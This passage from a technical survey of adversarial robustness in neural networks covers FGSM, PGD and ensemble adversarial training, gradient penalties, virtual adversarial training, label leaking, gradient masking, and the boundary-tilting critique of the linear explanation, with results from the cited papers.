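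Adversarial training made networks much more resistant to attack than training on random noise of the same size. Under FGSM at a radius of 0.25, the error rate of Goodfellow and colleagues' maxout network was 89.4% after ordinary training and 17.9% after adversarial training. They also trained control networks on noisy images. The FGSM error rate was 86.2% when they randomly added or subtracted 0.25 at each pixel, and 90.4% when they drew each change uniformly from the range between −0.25 and 0.25. As in the coin-toss example, the effects of random changes mostly cancel, and in many cases the noise makes an image easier to classify. Goodfellow and colleagues compared adversarial training to searching through all the noisy versions of an image and training only on the hard ones.

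The protection was incomplete even against FGSM. When the adversarially trained network made a mistake, its average confidence in the wrong answer was 81.4%. Adversarial examples also still transferred between the two networks. The adversarially trained network misclassified 19.6% of the examples made on the original network, and the original misclassified 40.9% of those made on the adversarially trained one. All these figures come from single-step attacks, the kind used in training, so they don't measure how well the network resists attacks with more steps.

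Goodfellow and colleagues also tried perturbing the hidden layers instead of the input. When the hidden units had no upper limit on their output, training made their activations so large that a perturbation of fixed size no longer mattered. Rotating the activations avoided this problem, but regularised the network much less than perturbing the input did.

### Differentiating through the attack

The derivative of the sign function is zero everywhere except at zero, where it is undefined. Differentiating the FGSM objective with respect to the weights therefore treats the perturbation as a constant. If a small change in the weights turned one entry of the input gradient from slightly positive to slightly negative, FGSM would lower that pixel value by $\epsilon$ instead of raising it. The training gradient does not reflect this jump of $2\epsilon$, so, as Goodfellow and colleagues note, training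 does not account for how the adversary will react to changes in the model's parameters.

Goodfellow et al. also tried perturbations that vary smoothly with the weights, such as adding a scaled copy of the gradient, and let the optimiser differentiate through them. The regularising effect was much weaker, and they suspected this was because these adversarial examples were easier to classify.

If the loss were linear across the ball, ignoring how the perturbation changes with the weights would introduce no error. The derivative of $\epsilon\|\nabla_x\ell\|_1$ with respect to the weights also holds the signs of the gradient's entries fixed, multiplying the derivative of each entry by its sign and by $\epsilon$. The difference between the weight gradients at the perturbed and original images estimates this derivative. FGSM training therefore approximates a gradient penalty without computing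 second derivatives. The perturbation's dependence on the weights matters when the loss curves inside the ball, because FGSM may then miss the worst perturbation.

An explicit gradient penalty requires differentiating twice, first with respect to the input to obtain the penalty, and then with respect to the weights to lower it. Drucker and LeCun introduced this in 1992 as "double backpropagation", long before anyone had made adversarial examples for deep networks. They wanted better generalisation, on the theory that a small change in the input should not change the output much. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, adopted it as a defence and minimised

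$$\ell(x) + \lambda\,\|\nabla_x \ell(x)\|_2^2$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength. Squaring the norm makes the penalty fall hardest on the images where the loss is steepest.

*Unifying Adversarial Training Algorithms with Flexible Deep Data Gradient Regularization* (2016) reports that earlier researchers had difficulty computing the second differentiation and used approximations, such as penalising each layer separately. It offers an exact method in the style of backpropagation and describes the algorithm of Lyu and colleagues as heuristic. Lyu and colleagues had derived a gradient penalty, but in practice they trained on the perturbed image, as in FGSM training, which takes roughly twice the computation of ordinary training.

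With a Euclidean limit, that algorithm reduced the maxout network's MNIST error to 0.78%, and a convolutional version's from 0.45% to 0.39%. But Lyu and colleagues tested robustness only by adding random noise, which provides little evidence about robustness to attacks.

By 2017, Ross and Doshi-Velez could use standard software to compute the second derivatives that the gradient penalty requires. Each batch took slightly more than twice as long with the penalty as in ordinary training, and nearly three times as long with FGSM training in the same setup. They compared the two defences on MNIST, photographs of house numbers, and notMNIST, a set of letters. Against FGSM examples made on other networks, FGSM training sometimes did slightly better at radii up to 0.3, the radius used in its training, while the gradient penalty generally did better at larger radii.

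Attacks made directly on the gradient-penalised networks still seemed to succeed, and the resulting images also fooled every other network. Some of these images were not really adversarial, because the attack had changed what they showed. In a pilot study with eleven people, Ross and Doshi-Velez used an attack that keeps altering pixels until the network classifies the image as a chosen digit. For the gradient-penalised network, people also judged the chosen digit to be the most plausible label 16.4% of the time, compared with 2.0% for an undefended network. The attack apparently had to make the image look something like the chosen digit. The study was small, and a related difference, in how often people found the network's mistake unreasonable, fell just short of conventional statistical significance.

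### Training without labels

Each of these terms needs the correct label, because the loss compares the network's output with it. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, removed this requirement by using the network's current prediction in place of the label. Virtual adversarial training adds to the ordinary loss the term

$$\max_{\|r\|_2 \le \epsilon} D\big[\,p(\cdot \mid x),\; p(\cdot \mid x+r)\,\big]$$

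where $p(\cdot \mid x)$ is the set of class probabilities that the network assigns to $x$, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The term is large if some small perturbation $r$ changes the prediction a lot, whether or not the prediction was right. It can therefore use unlabelled images, which are usually much easier to collect.

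The FGSM method fails here because the gradient of the divergence is always zero at the original image. The divergence is never negative and is zero when $r$ is zero, so it has a minimum there. Miyato and colleagues instead used the second-order approximation $\tfrac{1}{2}r^\top H r$, where $H$ is the divergence's matrix of second derivatives. This approximation grows fastest along the eigenvector of $H$ with the largest eigenvalue.

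They estimated that direction with power iteration, which starts from a random direction, multiplies it by $H$, rescales the result to unit length and repeats. For an image with thousands of pixels, $H$ is far too large to work with directly, so they instead took the gradient of the divergence a tiny distance from the image, along the current direction, which gives almost the same answer as multiplying by $H$. One round was enough, and the whole method took at most about three times as long as ordinary training.

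Virtual adversarial training did well, mostly as measured by accuracy on unchanged images. On MNIST with all the labels, its error was 0.64%, lower than that of either kind of adversarial training tested. Its advantage over random perturbations was much larger when labels were scarce. With only 100 labelled digits, its error was 1.36%, compared with 6.81% for random perturbations. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, the errors were 14.87% and 18.56%.

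Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, applied both the labelled and the unlabelled versions to text. A word can't be changed by a tiny amount, so they perturbed its embedding, the list of numbers by which a network represents the word. They took a single step along the gradient and limited its Euclidean length. As with the hidden layers, training could make the embeddings so large that the perturbation became negligible. They prevented this by rescaling the embeddings to a fixed average and spread.

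Perturbing the word embeddings was meant only to regularise the classifier, no longer to defend it, since a perturbed embedding corresponds to no actual word and an attacker who supplies text presumably cannot alter embeddings. On IMDB film reviews, it lowered the error from 7.39% to 6.21% with labelled perturbations, and to 5.91% with virtual perturbations, which also used 50,000 unlabelled reviews. Random noise on the same labelled and unlabelled reviews reached only 6.78%. The embeddings also changed sensibly. "Bad" had been the third-closest word to "good", because both fit into the same sentences, but it fell to 19th or 21st place once training kept a small perturbation from turning one into the other.

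On Rotten Tomatoes, a set of short review snippets with few labels, virtual adversarial training raised the error from 17.9% to 19.1%. Miyato and colleagues speculated that the term for unlabelled text had overwhelmed the supervised loss, so that training favoured stable predictions over correct ones.

### How much of the ball does one gradient describe?

All of these methods use derivatives taken at or very near the original image to approximate the network's behaviour throughout the ball around it. Virtual adversarial training uses a second-order expansion, but at $r=0$ the matrix $H$ depends only on the predicted probabilities and their first derivatives. The method therefore still relies on the network's response staying roughly linear out to the edge of the ball.

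Over short distances the assumption holds well. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with gradient penalties, single-step adversarial training and seven-step PGD, each at many strengths. They plotted average gradient size, vulnerability and accuracy against regularisation strength, and the curves for the different methods nearly coincided. Vulnerability was almost a function of average gradient size alone, whichever method they used. They concluded that large gradients are the primary cause of adversarial examples. But their attack changed each pixel value by at most 0.5% of its range, about a sixth of the 8/255 limit now usual for CIFAR-10.

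Ross and Doshi-Velez's results suggest that FGSM training is no longer equivalent to a gradient penalty at larger radii. FGSM training at a radius of 0.3 left the input gradients about as large as ordinary training did, while the explicit penalty made them much smaller. At that radius, FGSM training was evidently doing something other than flattening the loss at the original image. The two defences also failed on different images, and combining them on the house numbers gave more protection than either alone.

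Neither a gradient penalty nor the FGSM term controls the loss throughout the ball. A gradient penalty is zero if the loss is flat at the image, even if it climbs steeply halfway to the edge. The FGSM term measures the loss at one corner of the cube of permitted perturbations, which has $2^{3072}$ corners for a CIFAR-10 image. If the loss is close to linear, it is highest at that corner, but nothing in the FGSM objective keeps the loss linear during training.

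## Why did networks trained on single-step attacks fail against stronger attacks?

Adversarial training began on handwritten digits and other small images. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) applied it to ImageNet and trained a network that classified photographs almost as well under single-step attacks as without them. Attacks with more steps still fooled this network about as often as they fooled a network trained without adversarial examples.

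### Single-step training on ImageNet

Kurakin and colleagues used Inception v3, a deep convolutional network, and trained it in batches of 32 images. In each batch they replaced 16 images with adversarial versions computed against the current weights, left the other 16 unchanged, and minimised

$$\frac{1}{(m-k)+\lambda k}\left(\sum_{i \in \text{clean}} \ell(x_i) + \lambda \sum_{i \in \text{adv}} \ell(x_i^{\text{adv}})\right)$$

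with $m$ = 32, $k$ = 16 and $\lambda$ = 0.3. The adversarial images therefore made up half the batch but carried only 23% of the weight. Replacing all 32 images lowered clean accuracy from 77.6% to 76.3% and added almost no robustness.

For most experiments they did not use FGSM, which raises the loss for the correct class. They took a single step that lowers the loss for $y_{LL}$, the class that the network considers least likely:

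$$x^{\text{adv}} = x - \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(x;\, y_{LL}, \theta)\big)$$

They drew a new radius for each image, between 0 and 16 pixel units, because networks trained at one fixed radius seemed robust only at that radius. This was an early sign that the networks were not truly robust. The ball of radius 8 lies inside the ball of radius 16, so a network that is truly robust at 16 must also be robust at 8.

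The table gives the accuracy of an ordinary and an adversarially trained network on attacked images, with the radius in pixel units:

| Attack | Training | Radius 2 | Radius 4 | Radius 8 | Radius 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, least likely class | Ordinary | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| One step, least likely class | Adversarial | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Many steps, least likely class | Ordinary | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
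| Many steps, least likely class | Adversarial | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| Many steps, true class | Ordinary | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Many steps, true class | Adversarial | 30.0% | 25.2% | 23.5% | 23.2% |

The iterative attacks changed each pixel value by one unit per step and took 20 steps at radius 16. Against the version that targeted the least likely class, adversarial training raised accuracy at that radius only from 0.7% to 1.5%. Against the version that raised the loss for the true class, the adversarially trained network was slightly less accurate than the ordinary one at every radius.

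Adversarial training on ImageNet lowered accuracy on unchanged photographs from 78.4% to 77.6%, whereas on MNIST it had improved accuracy. Kurakin and colleagues attributed the difference to underfitting, since ImageNet networks still make many errors on their training data.

They also tried training on iterative adversarial examples, but this took a lot of computation and did not make the network robust. They suspected that robustness would require much larger networks. Iterative attacks transferred poorly between networks, however, which gave some indirect protection. At radius 16, FGSM images that fooled one copy of Inception v3 fooled a second copy 56–58% of the time, compared with 13–15% for iterative images aimed at the least likely class. An attacker without access to the weights would therefore have to rely mostly on single-step attacks, which the trained network seemed to resist.

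### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues also trained a network on FGSM itself, and it classified attacked images better than clean ones. Its accuracy was 88.7% on FGSM images at radius 8 and 76.6% on clean images. They called this effect label leaking.

FGSM needs the true label to compute its perturbation. Kurakin and colleagues believed that this simple, predictable transformation leaves a trace of the label in the image, which the network learns to recognise. They counted a label as leaked if the network classified an image correctly when the attack used the true label, but wrongly when it did not. The effect vanished for attacks that did not use the true label. It also vanished for iterative attacks, presumably because their perturbations are too varied to recognise. The adversarially trained MNIST network of 2014 had also leaked labels, but at most 79 out of 10,000, too few to notice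 among the errors the attack caused.

They advised against measuring robustness with attacks that use the true label, and suggested giving FGSM the network's predicted label instead. Training on this version of FGSM barely helped, however. Accuracy under ordinary FGSM at radius 16 was 40.0%, compared with 36.7% without adversarial training. Training on steps towards the least likely class or a random class gave about 72%.

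In *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017) trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 with steps towards the least likely class, so it never trained on perturbations computed from true labels. It still showed label leaking, with 95.2% accuracy on FGSM images at radius 16 compared with 92.3% on clean images. Under an iterative attack at radius 4, its accuracy was 9.2%.

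Na and colleagues proposed that label leaking comes from the shape of the loss. On a smaller network, they compared the input gradient at the original image with the gradient at points further along the FGSM direction. After adversarial training, the correlation between the two fell quickly and became slightly negative between about one and three pixel units from the image. Where it is negative, moving further in the original direction lowers the loss, so a larger FGSM step can make an image easier to classify. Na and colleagues therefore considered label leaking a natural result of adversarial training. Their test attack still used the true label, so they did not show that the effect persists when the attack doesn't use it, as Kurakin and colleagues advised. The ImageNet table gives a hint that it may, because accuracy rose slightly as the radius grew from 2 to 8 under a single-step attack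 that used no true labels in training or testing.

Later evidence shows that some networks do infer labels from perturbations. *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2023) studied CIFAR-10 networks after catastrophic overfitting, a sudden loss of robustness during single-step training. The researchers gave FGSM a random label for each image and checked whether the network predicted that label. A network trained at radius 16/255 did so for over 90% of images, and one trained at 8/255 did so for about 40%. In another test at 8/255, removing one channel from the first layer cut accuracy on ordinary FGSM images from 99.3% to 13.0%, while clean accuracy hardly changed. These results support Kurakin and colleagues' explanation, at least for collapsed networks, though a curved loss surface could also contribute.

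### Two ways to lower the single-step loss

Label leaking inflates the measured accuracy under FGSM, but it does not explain why the adversarial examples were still there. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, traced the failure to the training objective. Single-step training tries to minimise the loss at one perturbed image, $\ell(x+\delta_{\text{FGSM}})$, and a flexible network can do this in two very different ways. One is to become robust, so that the loss is low everywhere in the ball:

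$$\ell(x+\delta_{\text{FGSM}}) \approx \max_{\delta \in B(\epsilon)} \ell(x+\delta) \approx 0$$

The other is to change the loss surface so that FGSM no longer finds a bad perturbation:

$$\ell(x+\delta_{\text{FGSM}}) \ll \max_{\delta \in B(\epsilon)} \ell(x+\delta)$$

A network can reach a global minimum of the single-step training objective either by becoming robust or by making the attack produce weak perturbations, so the training loss does not distinguish the two outcomes. Tramèr and colleagues called the second a degenerate minimum. It exists because the same weights determine both how the network classifies an image and which perturbation the attack produces. They compared it to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its formal objective in a way its designer did not intend.

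A loss curve over a single pixel value shows how an attack can miss a high loss nearby. Let $\delta$ be the change in that value, let the perturbation radius be 1, and let the loss be

$$\ell(\delta) = 0.2 - 0.1\,\delta + 5\max(0,\; \delta - 0.2)$$

At the original image the loss is 0.2, so the network gives the correct class a probability of 82%. The curve is almost flat there, with a slope of −0.1. Because the slope is negative, FGSM moves to $\delta = -1$, where the loss is 0.3, as the Taylor expansion predicts. This takes it away from the adversarial example on the other side, where the curve turns sharply upwards at $\delta = 0.2$ and the loss reaches 4.1 at $\delta = 1$, which gives the correct class a probability of less than 2%.

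Taking more steps from the original image would not help the attack, because the slope points the same way all along that side. Starting from a random point might help. If the attack starts at $\delta = 0.5$, for example, the slope is 4.9, and one further step of 0.5 reaches the maximum.

This is gradient masking, in which gradients no longer lead an attack to adversarial examples that still exist. FGSM ignores the size of the gradient, so a shallow slope is not enough to cause masking. The slope must also have the wrong sign, or be exactly zero, in which case FGSM does not move. A steep slope can also mislead an attack if the loss reverses direction a short distance away.

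*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) uses the term "gradient masking" for defences that leave a model without useful gradients, and describes a way around them. The attacker asks the target model to label some images, trains a substitute on those labels, and computes adversarial examples on the substitute. This worked against defensive distillation, which trains a network on the softened outputs of another. Distillation blocked FGSM images computed directly on the defended network, probably because it shrinks the gradients around the training images, but FGSM images computed on a substitute still fooled the network.

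The same test revealed masking in an MNIST network trained on FGSM images at radius 0.15. At radius 0.3, FGSM succeeded on 10.1% of images when computed on the network itself and on 38.5% when computed on a substitute. When the training radius was also 0.3, both rates were around 1%, and *Practical Black-Box Attacks* concludes that training on larger perturbations prevents the attack. That conclusion was too optimistic, because one of the MNIST networks that Tramèr and colleagues trained with FGSM at 0.3 misclassified 3.7% of the FGSM images computed on itself but 29.3% of those computed on a different architecture.

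### Transferred attacks and a random first step

Tramèr and colleagues then tested Kurakin and colleagues' Inception v3 network at radius 16/256. Single-step perturbations computed on the network itself raised its error rate only from 22.0% on clean images to 26.6%. The same attack raised it to 35–36% when computed on ordinary networks and transferred, so other networks' gradients produced stronger attacks than the network's own.

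Perturbations computed on the adversarially trained network were also weaker against other models. They caused an error rate of 31.1% on an ordinary Inception v4 network, compared with 39.2% for perturbations from an ordinary Inception v3. The attack had therefore become worse at producing adversarial examples. If the trained network had only learned to classify the attack images correctly, those images should have fooled other networks as often as before.

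The most striking test added a random step before the attack. Tramèr and colleagues first moved every pixel value up or down at random by half the radius, then computed the gradient at the new point and used the other half for the attack step:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(z), \qquad x^{\text{adv}} = x' + (\epsilon-\alpha)\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x'} \ell(x')\big)$$

Here $z$ is a vector of random numbers and $\alpha$ is $\epsilon/2$. The formula gives the FGSM version; the ImageNet version aimed the second step at the least likely class. This attack raised the error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%, although it computed only one gradient and half of its movement was random. A two-step attack that started at the original image reached only 58.3%, so on this network the gradient at the original image was a worse first step than a random direction. On the ordinary network, the two-step attack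 was stronger than the one with a random first step.

They also compared the single-step attack with an iterative attack on 1,000 images. The single step reached on average 19% of the loss that the iterative attack found on the ordinary network, and 7% on the adversarially trained one. (The paper says "within 19%" of the optimum, but the figure falls as the attack gets weaker, so it must be a share of the loss.) The average cosine similarity between the two perturbations also fell, from 0.13 before adversarial training to 0.02 after it. Yet the average length of the input gradient rose from 0.10 to 0.17. The loss was sharply curved around the images, and plots showed that the steep slope at an image was a poor guide to the wider surface.

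### Separating the attack from the network

If a network can weaken the attack it trains on, one remedy is to compute the attack on a different network. In ensemble adversarial training, Tramèr and colleagues alternated between perturbations computed on the current network and perturbations computed on fixed networks trained beforehand. Training the current network could not weaken the perturbations from the fixed networks. Because adversarial examples transfer between networks, these perturbations were still reasonably good attacks. They could also take less computation, since the gradients of a fixed network need computing only once.

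Ensemble training made networks more robust to attackers without access to the weights. The worst error rate of Inception ResNet v2, a larger network, under attacks transferred from networks not used in training was 44.4% after ordinary training, 34.5% after single-step training and 27.0% after ensemble training. Its error rate on clean images rose only from 19.8% to 20.2%. The ensemble-trained network placed first among 70 entries in the first round of a 2017 competition in which attackers could not see the defending model.

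Ensemble training also reduced the masking. With three fixed networks, the single-step attack on Inception v3 again reached 18% of the loss found by the iterative attack, almost the same as on the ordinary network. The error rate under that single-step attack rose from 26.6% to 43.3%, partly because the network had seen fewer such perturbations in training. But an attacker with the weights could still defeat these networks with iterative attacks or a random first step, at about the same rates as after single-step training. The theoretical guarantee for ensemble training is similarly limited to future attacks not much stronger than those used in training.

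### Training on a multi-step attack

Mądry and colleagues kept the attack on the current network and made it stronger. They trained the same wide CIFAR-10 network in three ways and tested each version at radius 8/255:

| Training | Clean | FGSM | Random step, then FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 25.1% | 3.5% |
| FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 95.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 87.3% | 56.1% | 60.3% | 45.8% |

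The FGSM-trained network had by far the highest accuracy under FGSM, even higher than its own accuracy on clean images, an effect called label leaking. Under PGD, it misclassified every image, doing slightly worse than the undefended network. Mądry and colleagues attributed label leaking to the narrow range of images that FGSM produces, which a network can easily overfit. The FGSM-trained network was also weak against transferred attacks, with only 53.7% accuracy on FGSM images made using an ordinary network.

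The random first step that had revealed the ImageNet network's weakness made no difference here. The misleading region around each image may have been wider, or the random step may have been too small to leave it. Using a random first step in training doesn't solve the problem either. Tramèr and colleagues trained an MNIST network on attacks with a random first step, and its accuracy was over 90% against those attacks but 18.0% against PGD with 20 steps.

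PGD training protects the network but requires a lot of computation. For each batch, ordinary training computes one gradient, FGSM training computes two, and PGD training with seven steps computes eight. With the 40 steps that Mądry and colleagues used on MNIST, it computes 41. PGD training also needs a large network. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, the networks gave every image the same label, although they could learn to classify unchanged images. This fits Kurakin and colleagues' suspicion that their own networks were too small for iterative training.

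PGD became the standard attack for adversarial training despite the computation it requires. *Make Some Noise* (2022) describes how researchers later returned to single-step methods to reduce that computation and encountered catastrophic overfitting.

PGD also follows gradients, so masking can affect it too. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) deliberately produces masking by combining single-step training with a random start and label smoothing, which replaces the all-or-nothing training label with a softer one, and reports that label smoothing can inflate estimates of robustness. Li, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training*, argue that even multi-step training can end in a degenerate minimum. On MNIST, a network trained with PGD under the max norm had an accuracy of 92.8% under PGD with a Euclidean limit. Its accuracy fell to zero under an attack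 that used the same limit but averaged the gradient over many noisy copies of the image. However, the network still scored 91.3% against the new attack under the max norm, which it had been trained for, and Li and colleagues saw no similar effect on CIFAR-10. Their result is therefore mainly evidence of weakness under limits that training did not cover, rather than of a failure of PGD training under the limit it used.

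### Less linear, but no safer

Goodfellow and colleagues had hoped for networks nonlinear enough to resist attack. Single-step training did reduce the linearity that FGSM relies on near the training images, but the networks still had adversarial examples. Making the loss less linear is therefore not enough to make a network robust, and it also matters where the loss becomes curved.

These results do not refute the linear explanation. After its random step, Tramèr and colleagues' attack used the same linear approximation as any other single-step attack. It caused an error rate of 64.8% on the adversarially trained network, close to the 69.6% that the plain single-step attack caused on the ordinary one. The loss a short distance from the image was apparently still linear enough for one gradient to find an adversarial example. But the ordinary network was not very linear at this radius either,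 since a single step reached only about a fifth of the loss that an iterative attack did. A rough linear approximation was evidently enough to cause a misclassification.

Tramèr and colleagues expected nearly linear networks to have more difficulty reaching the degenerate minimum. After FGSM training, the single-step attack reached 16% of the loss found by an iterative attack on their nearly linear MNIST network, which had only fully connected layers, compared with 0% on two convolutional networks. This only partly supports the idea, because a random first step still raised the fully connected network's error rate from 25.5% to 47.5%.

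The degenerate minimum is possible only if the loss is nonlinear inside the perturbation ball. If the training objective kept the loss linear there as the weights changed, single-step training could produce real robustness with two gradient computations per batch.

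## Does the linear explanation survive its critics' tests?

A single step along the input gradient fools most ordinary networks, but this does not establish that linearity makes them vulnerable. Tanay and Griffin (2016) challenged the linear explanation in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. They argued that its dimension argument fails, that some linear classifiers have no adversarial examples, and that the adversarial examples of other linear classifiers look unlike those of deep networks. Other researchers measured how linear trained networks are, or tried to protect networks by making them less linear.

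### The signal grows with the image too

In the 2014 argument, the change in activation caused by a perturbation aligned with the weights grows with the number of pixels. Tanay and Griffin pointed out that the activation of the original image, $w^\top x$, grows just as fast if the weights and pixel values keep the same distributions. With a hundred times as many pixels, an attacker can shift the activation a hundred times as far, but changing the class also requires a shift a hundred times as large.

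They tested this on handwritten 3s and 7s, both at the original 28 × 28 pixels and enlarged to 200 × 200 by interpolation. They added a little random noise to both versions and trained a linear support vector machine (SVM) on each. An SVM is a linear classifier much like logistic regression, but it is trained to leave the widest gap between the classes. Both SVMs had an error rate of 2.7%. To make them misclassify 99% of the test digits, the perturbation needed a Euclidean length of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. Spread evenly, that is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so the attack was no harder to see on the large images, even though they had 51 times as many pixels.

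Interpolation adds pixels without adding information, since each new pixel is nearly a copy of its neighbours. The experiment therefore shows that higher resolution alone does not make a linear classifier easier to fool. It provides little evidence about extra dimensions that carry weak signals of their own. The objection also does not affect the comparison with random noise, which still moves the activation far less than an aligned perturbation of the same size.

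### Linear classifiers that resist attack

For their second objection, Tanay and Griffin made two classes of 100 × 100 images. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM trained on 5,000 images of each class separated them perfectly, with weights near 0 on the left half and near 1 on the right.

If the weights are exactly 0 and 1, a black right half gives an activation of 0 and a white one gives 5,000, so the boundary lies at 2,500. Adding $\epsilon$ to every pixel on the right raises the activation by 5,000$\epsilon$, which matches the 2014 arithmetic. But reaching the boundary from black takes $\epsilon$ = 0.5, which turns the right half mid-grey. Raising $\epsilon$ to 1 turns it white, which makes the image a real member of the other class. The classifier therefore has no adversarial examples, even though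 it is linear and has 10,000 inputs.

The two artificial classes are inconsistent with the claim that linear behaviour in high-dimensional spaces is sufficient to cause adversarial examples. An attack on a linear classifier succeeds when $\epsilon\|w\|_1$ exceeds the margin, and linearity determines neither quantity. The classes are consistent with the weaker claim, which Goodfellow and colleagues made in one place, that a linear model *can* have adversarial examples.

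The distribution of the weights matters as well. Nayebi and Ganguli (2017), in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, considered a linear classifier that compares an image with two templates, $w_1$ and $w_2$, at right angles to each other. If the image is $w_1$ itself, the smallest max-norm perturbation that changes its class is

$$\epsilon_{\min} = \frac{\|w_1\|_2^2}{\|w_2-w_1\|_1}$$

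For templates of fixed Euclidean length, the denominator is large when the weights are similar in size and small when a few are large and most are near zero. In simulations with 20,000 dimensions, this threshold, relative to the image's average brightness, was almost 40% higher for more uneven weights than for normally distributed ones. The calculation uses the template as the image, which assumes that the image is as uneven as the weights, so the gain may be smaller on real photographs.

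Tanay and Griffin's third objection is that the perturbations that fool GoogLeNet and logistic regression look different. The FGSM perturbation that made GoogLeNet misclassify an image as a gibbon was invisible and looked like fine-grained noise. The perturbations that made logistic regression confuse 3s and 7s were easy to see and varied smoothly across the image. Goodfellow and colleagues had found no recognisable relation between the logistic regression weights and the two digits, but Tanay and Griffin showed that the weights resemble the average 3 minus the average 7. They concluded that a simple classifier's failure under a large, visible change does not explain why a sophisticated one fails under an invisible change.

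### A boundary tilted towards the data

Tanay and Griffin proposed that adversarial examples exist when the boundary between two classes lies close to the data. Real images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. If the boundary tilts far enough along a direction in which the images hardly vary, it can pass very close to them and still separate them correctly.

Suppose every image has two coordinates, the classes sit at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the classifier uses the sign of $x_1\cos\delta + x_2\sin\delta$. The second coordinate is always zero in the data, so the classifier labels every image correctly at any angle $\delta$ below 90°. The distance from each image to the boundary is $\cos\delta$, which is 1 when the boundary is vertical ($\delta = 0$) but only 0.10 when $\delta$ is 84°. At 84°, the shortest path across the boundary runs almost entirely along the second coordinate,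 which carries no information about the class.

In general, Tanay and Griffin measured the tilt as a deviation angle from the nearest centroid classifier, which assigns an image to the class whose average image is closer. If $i$ and $j$ are the average images of the two classes, and the boundary passes midway between them, its distance from each is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|j-i\|\cos\delta$$

A large tilt of the boundary may barely reduce accuracy. In one of the critics' calculations, the variance of the data was a million times smaller along the direction of the tilt than across it, and tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changed the label of only 0.2% of the images.

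To find out why a learning algorithm would choose such a boundary, Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of the images in their black-and-white problem with pure noise, which no classifier can label reliably. An SVM allowed to misclassify some training images had a deviation angle of about 3°. When they forced the SVM to fit every training image, overfitting tilted the boundary to an angle of 87°, and the perturbations became faint and noisy, like those that fool GoogLeNet.

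The same happened on the 3s and 7s as the regularisation weakened. The angle grew from about 4° to 83°, where the boundary is only an eighth as far from the average images as it could be. At the weakest settings, the SVM fitted its training data almost perfectly, but its test error rose and its weights looked like random noise. Tanay and Griffin hypothesised that deep networks have adversarial examples for a similar reason, and that suitable regularisation might remove them.

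*A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, a later explainer on Tanay's website, works out why the strength of regularisation controls the angle. L2 regularisation adds $\lambda\|w\|_2^2$ to the training loss to keep the weights small. The margin of an image equals $\|w\|_2\, d$, where $d$ is its distance from the boundary, counted as negative if the image is on the wrong side. When $\|w\|_2$ is small, the logistic loss is nearly linear in that distance:

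$$\log\big(1+e^{-\|w\|_2 d}\big) \approx \log 2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|_2\, d$$

When $\|w\|_2$ is small, lowering the average loss means raising the images' average distance from the boundary, which turns the boundary towards that of the nearest centroid classifier. When $\|w\|_2$ is large, correctly classified images contribute almost nothing to the loss unless they lie very near the boundary, so training concentrates on the few misclassified images and tilts the boundary to fit them.

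The explainer also tested the idea on LeNet, a small convolutional network, with MNIST digits. Raising the weight decay (L2 regularisation applied to networks) from 0.0001 to 0.1 lowered the test error from 1.6% to 1.2%. An attacker also needed larger perturbations, which looked more like the intended digit. This result is more encouraging than the one Goodfellow and colleagues got with L1 weight decay on a maxout network, but the explainer compared the perturbations on only one example of each digit and reported no accuracy under attack. It also acknowledges that weight decay seemed to help less as models became more nonlinear.

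Overfitting cannot fully explain adversarial examples, even for linear classifiers. When Tanay and Griffin rescaled each pixel by its spread before training and tuned the regularisation for the best accuracy, the SVM's test error was 1.2% but its angle was about 86°. Rescaling magnifies the directions in which the data hardly vary, so small weights no longer guarantee a large distance in the original image. Szegedy and colleagues objected to the overfitting explanation in 2013 because adversarial examples transfer between networks trained on separate data, and this objection also applies to the hypothesis about deep networks.

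Boundary tilting can occur in a linear classifier, so it contradicts only part of the 2014 account. A linear classifier still adds up many small changes along its weights. The tilt determines whether those changes can alter the predicted class while remaining too small for a person to see. Large weights on pixels that hardly vary increase $\epsilon\|w\|_1$ without increasing the margin much.

### Linear only where the network recognises an object

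Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015), in *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, tested whether networks are linear at all, using AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG, three convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. If a network acted as one linear classifier for all images, a perturbation would change a logit by the same amount whatever image it was added to. Ignoring any constant term, the network would also output that amount when given the perturbation alone. Luo and colleagues compared this output with the change the perturbation caused on a photograph, and in their examples the two were unrelated.

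The response was much more regular close to a photograph. Luo and colleagues drew a straight line between the logit at the original image and the logit at twice the smallest perturbation that fooled the network. At the halfway point, the error of this line was orders of magnitude smaller than the error of the prediction from the perturbation alone. The test is lenient, because a line fitted to both ends of a path will usually describe its middle better than a tangent drawn at the start. It shows that the logit changed fairly steadily as the perturbation grew, but not that the gradient at the original image would have predicted the change.

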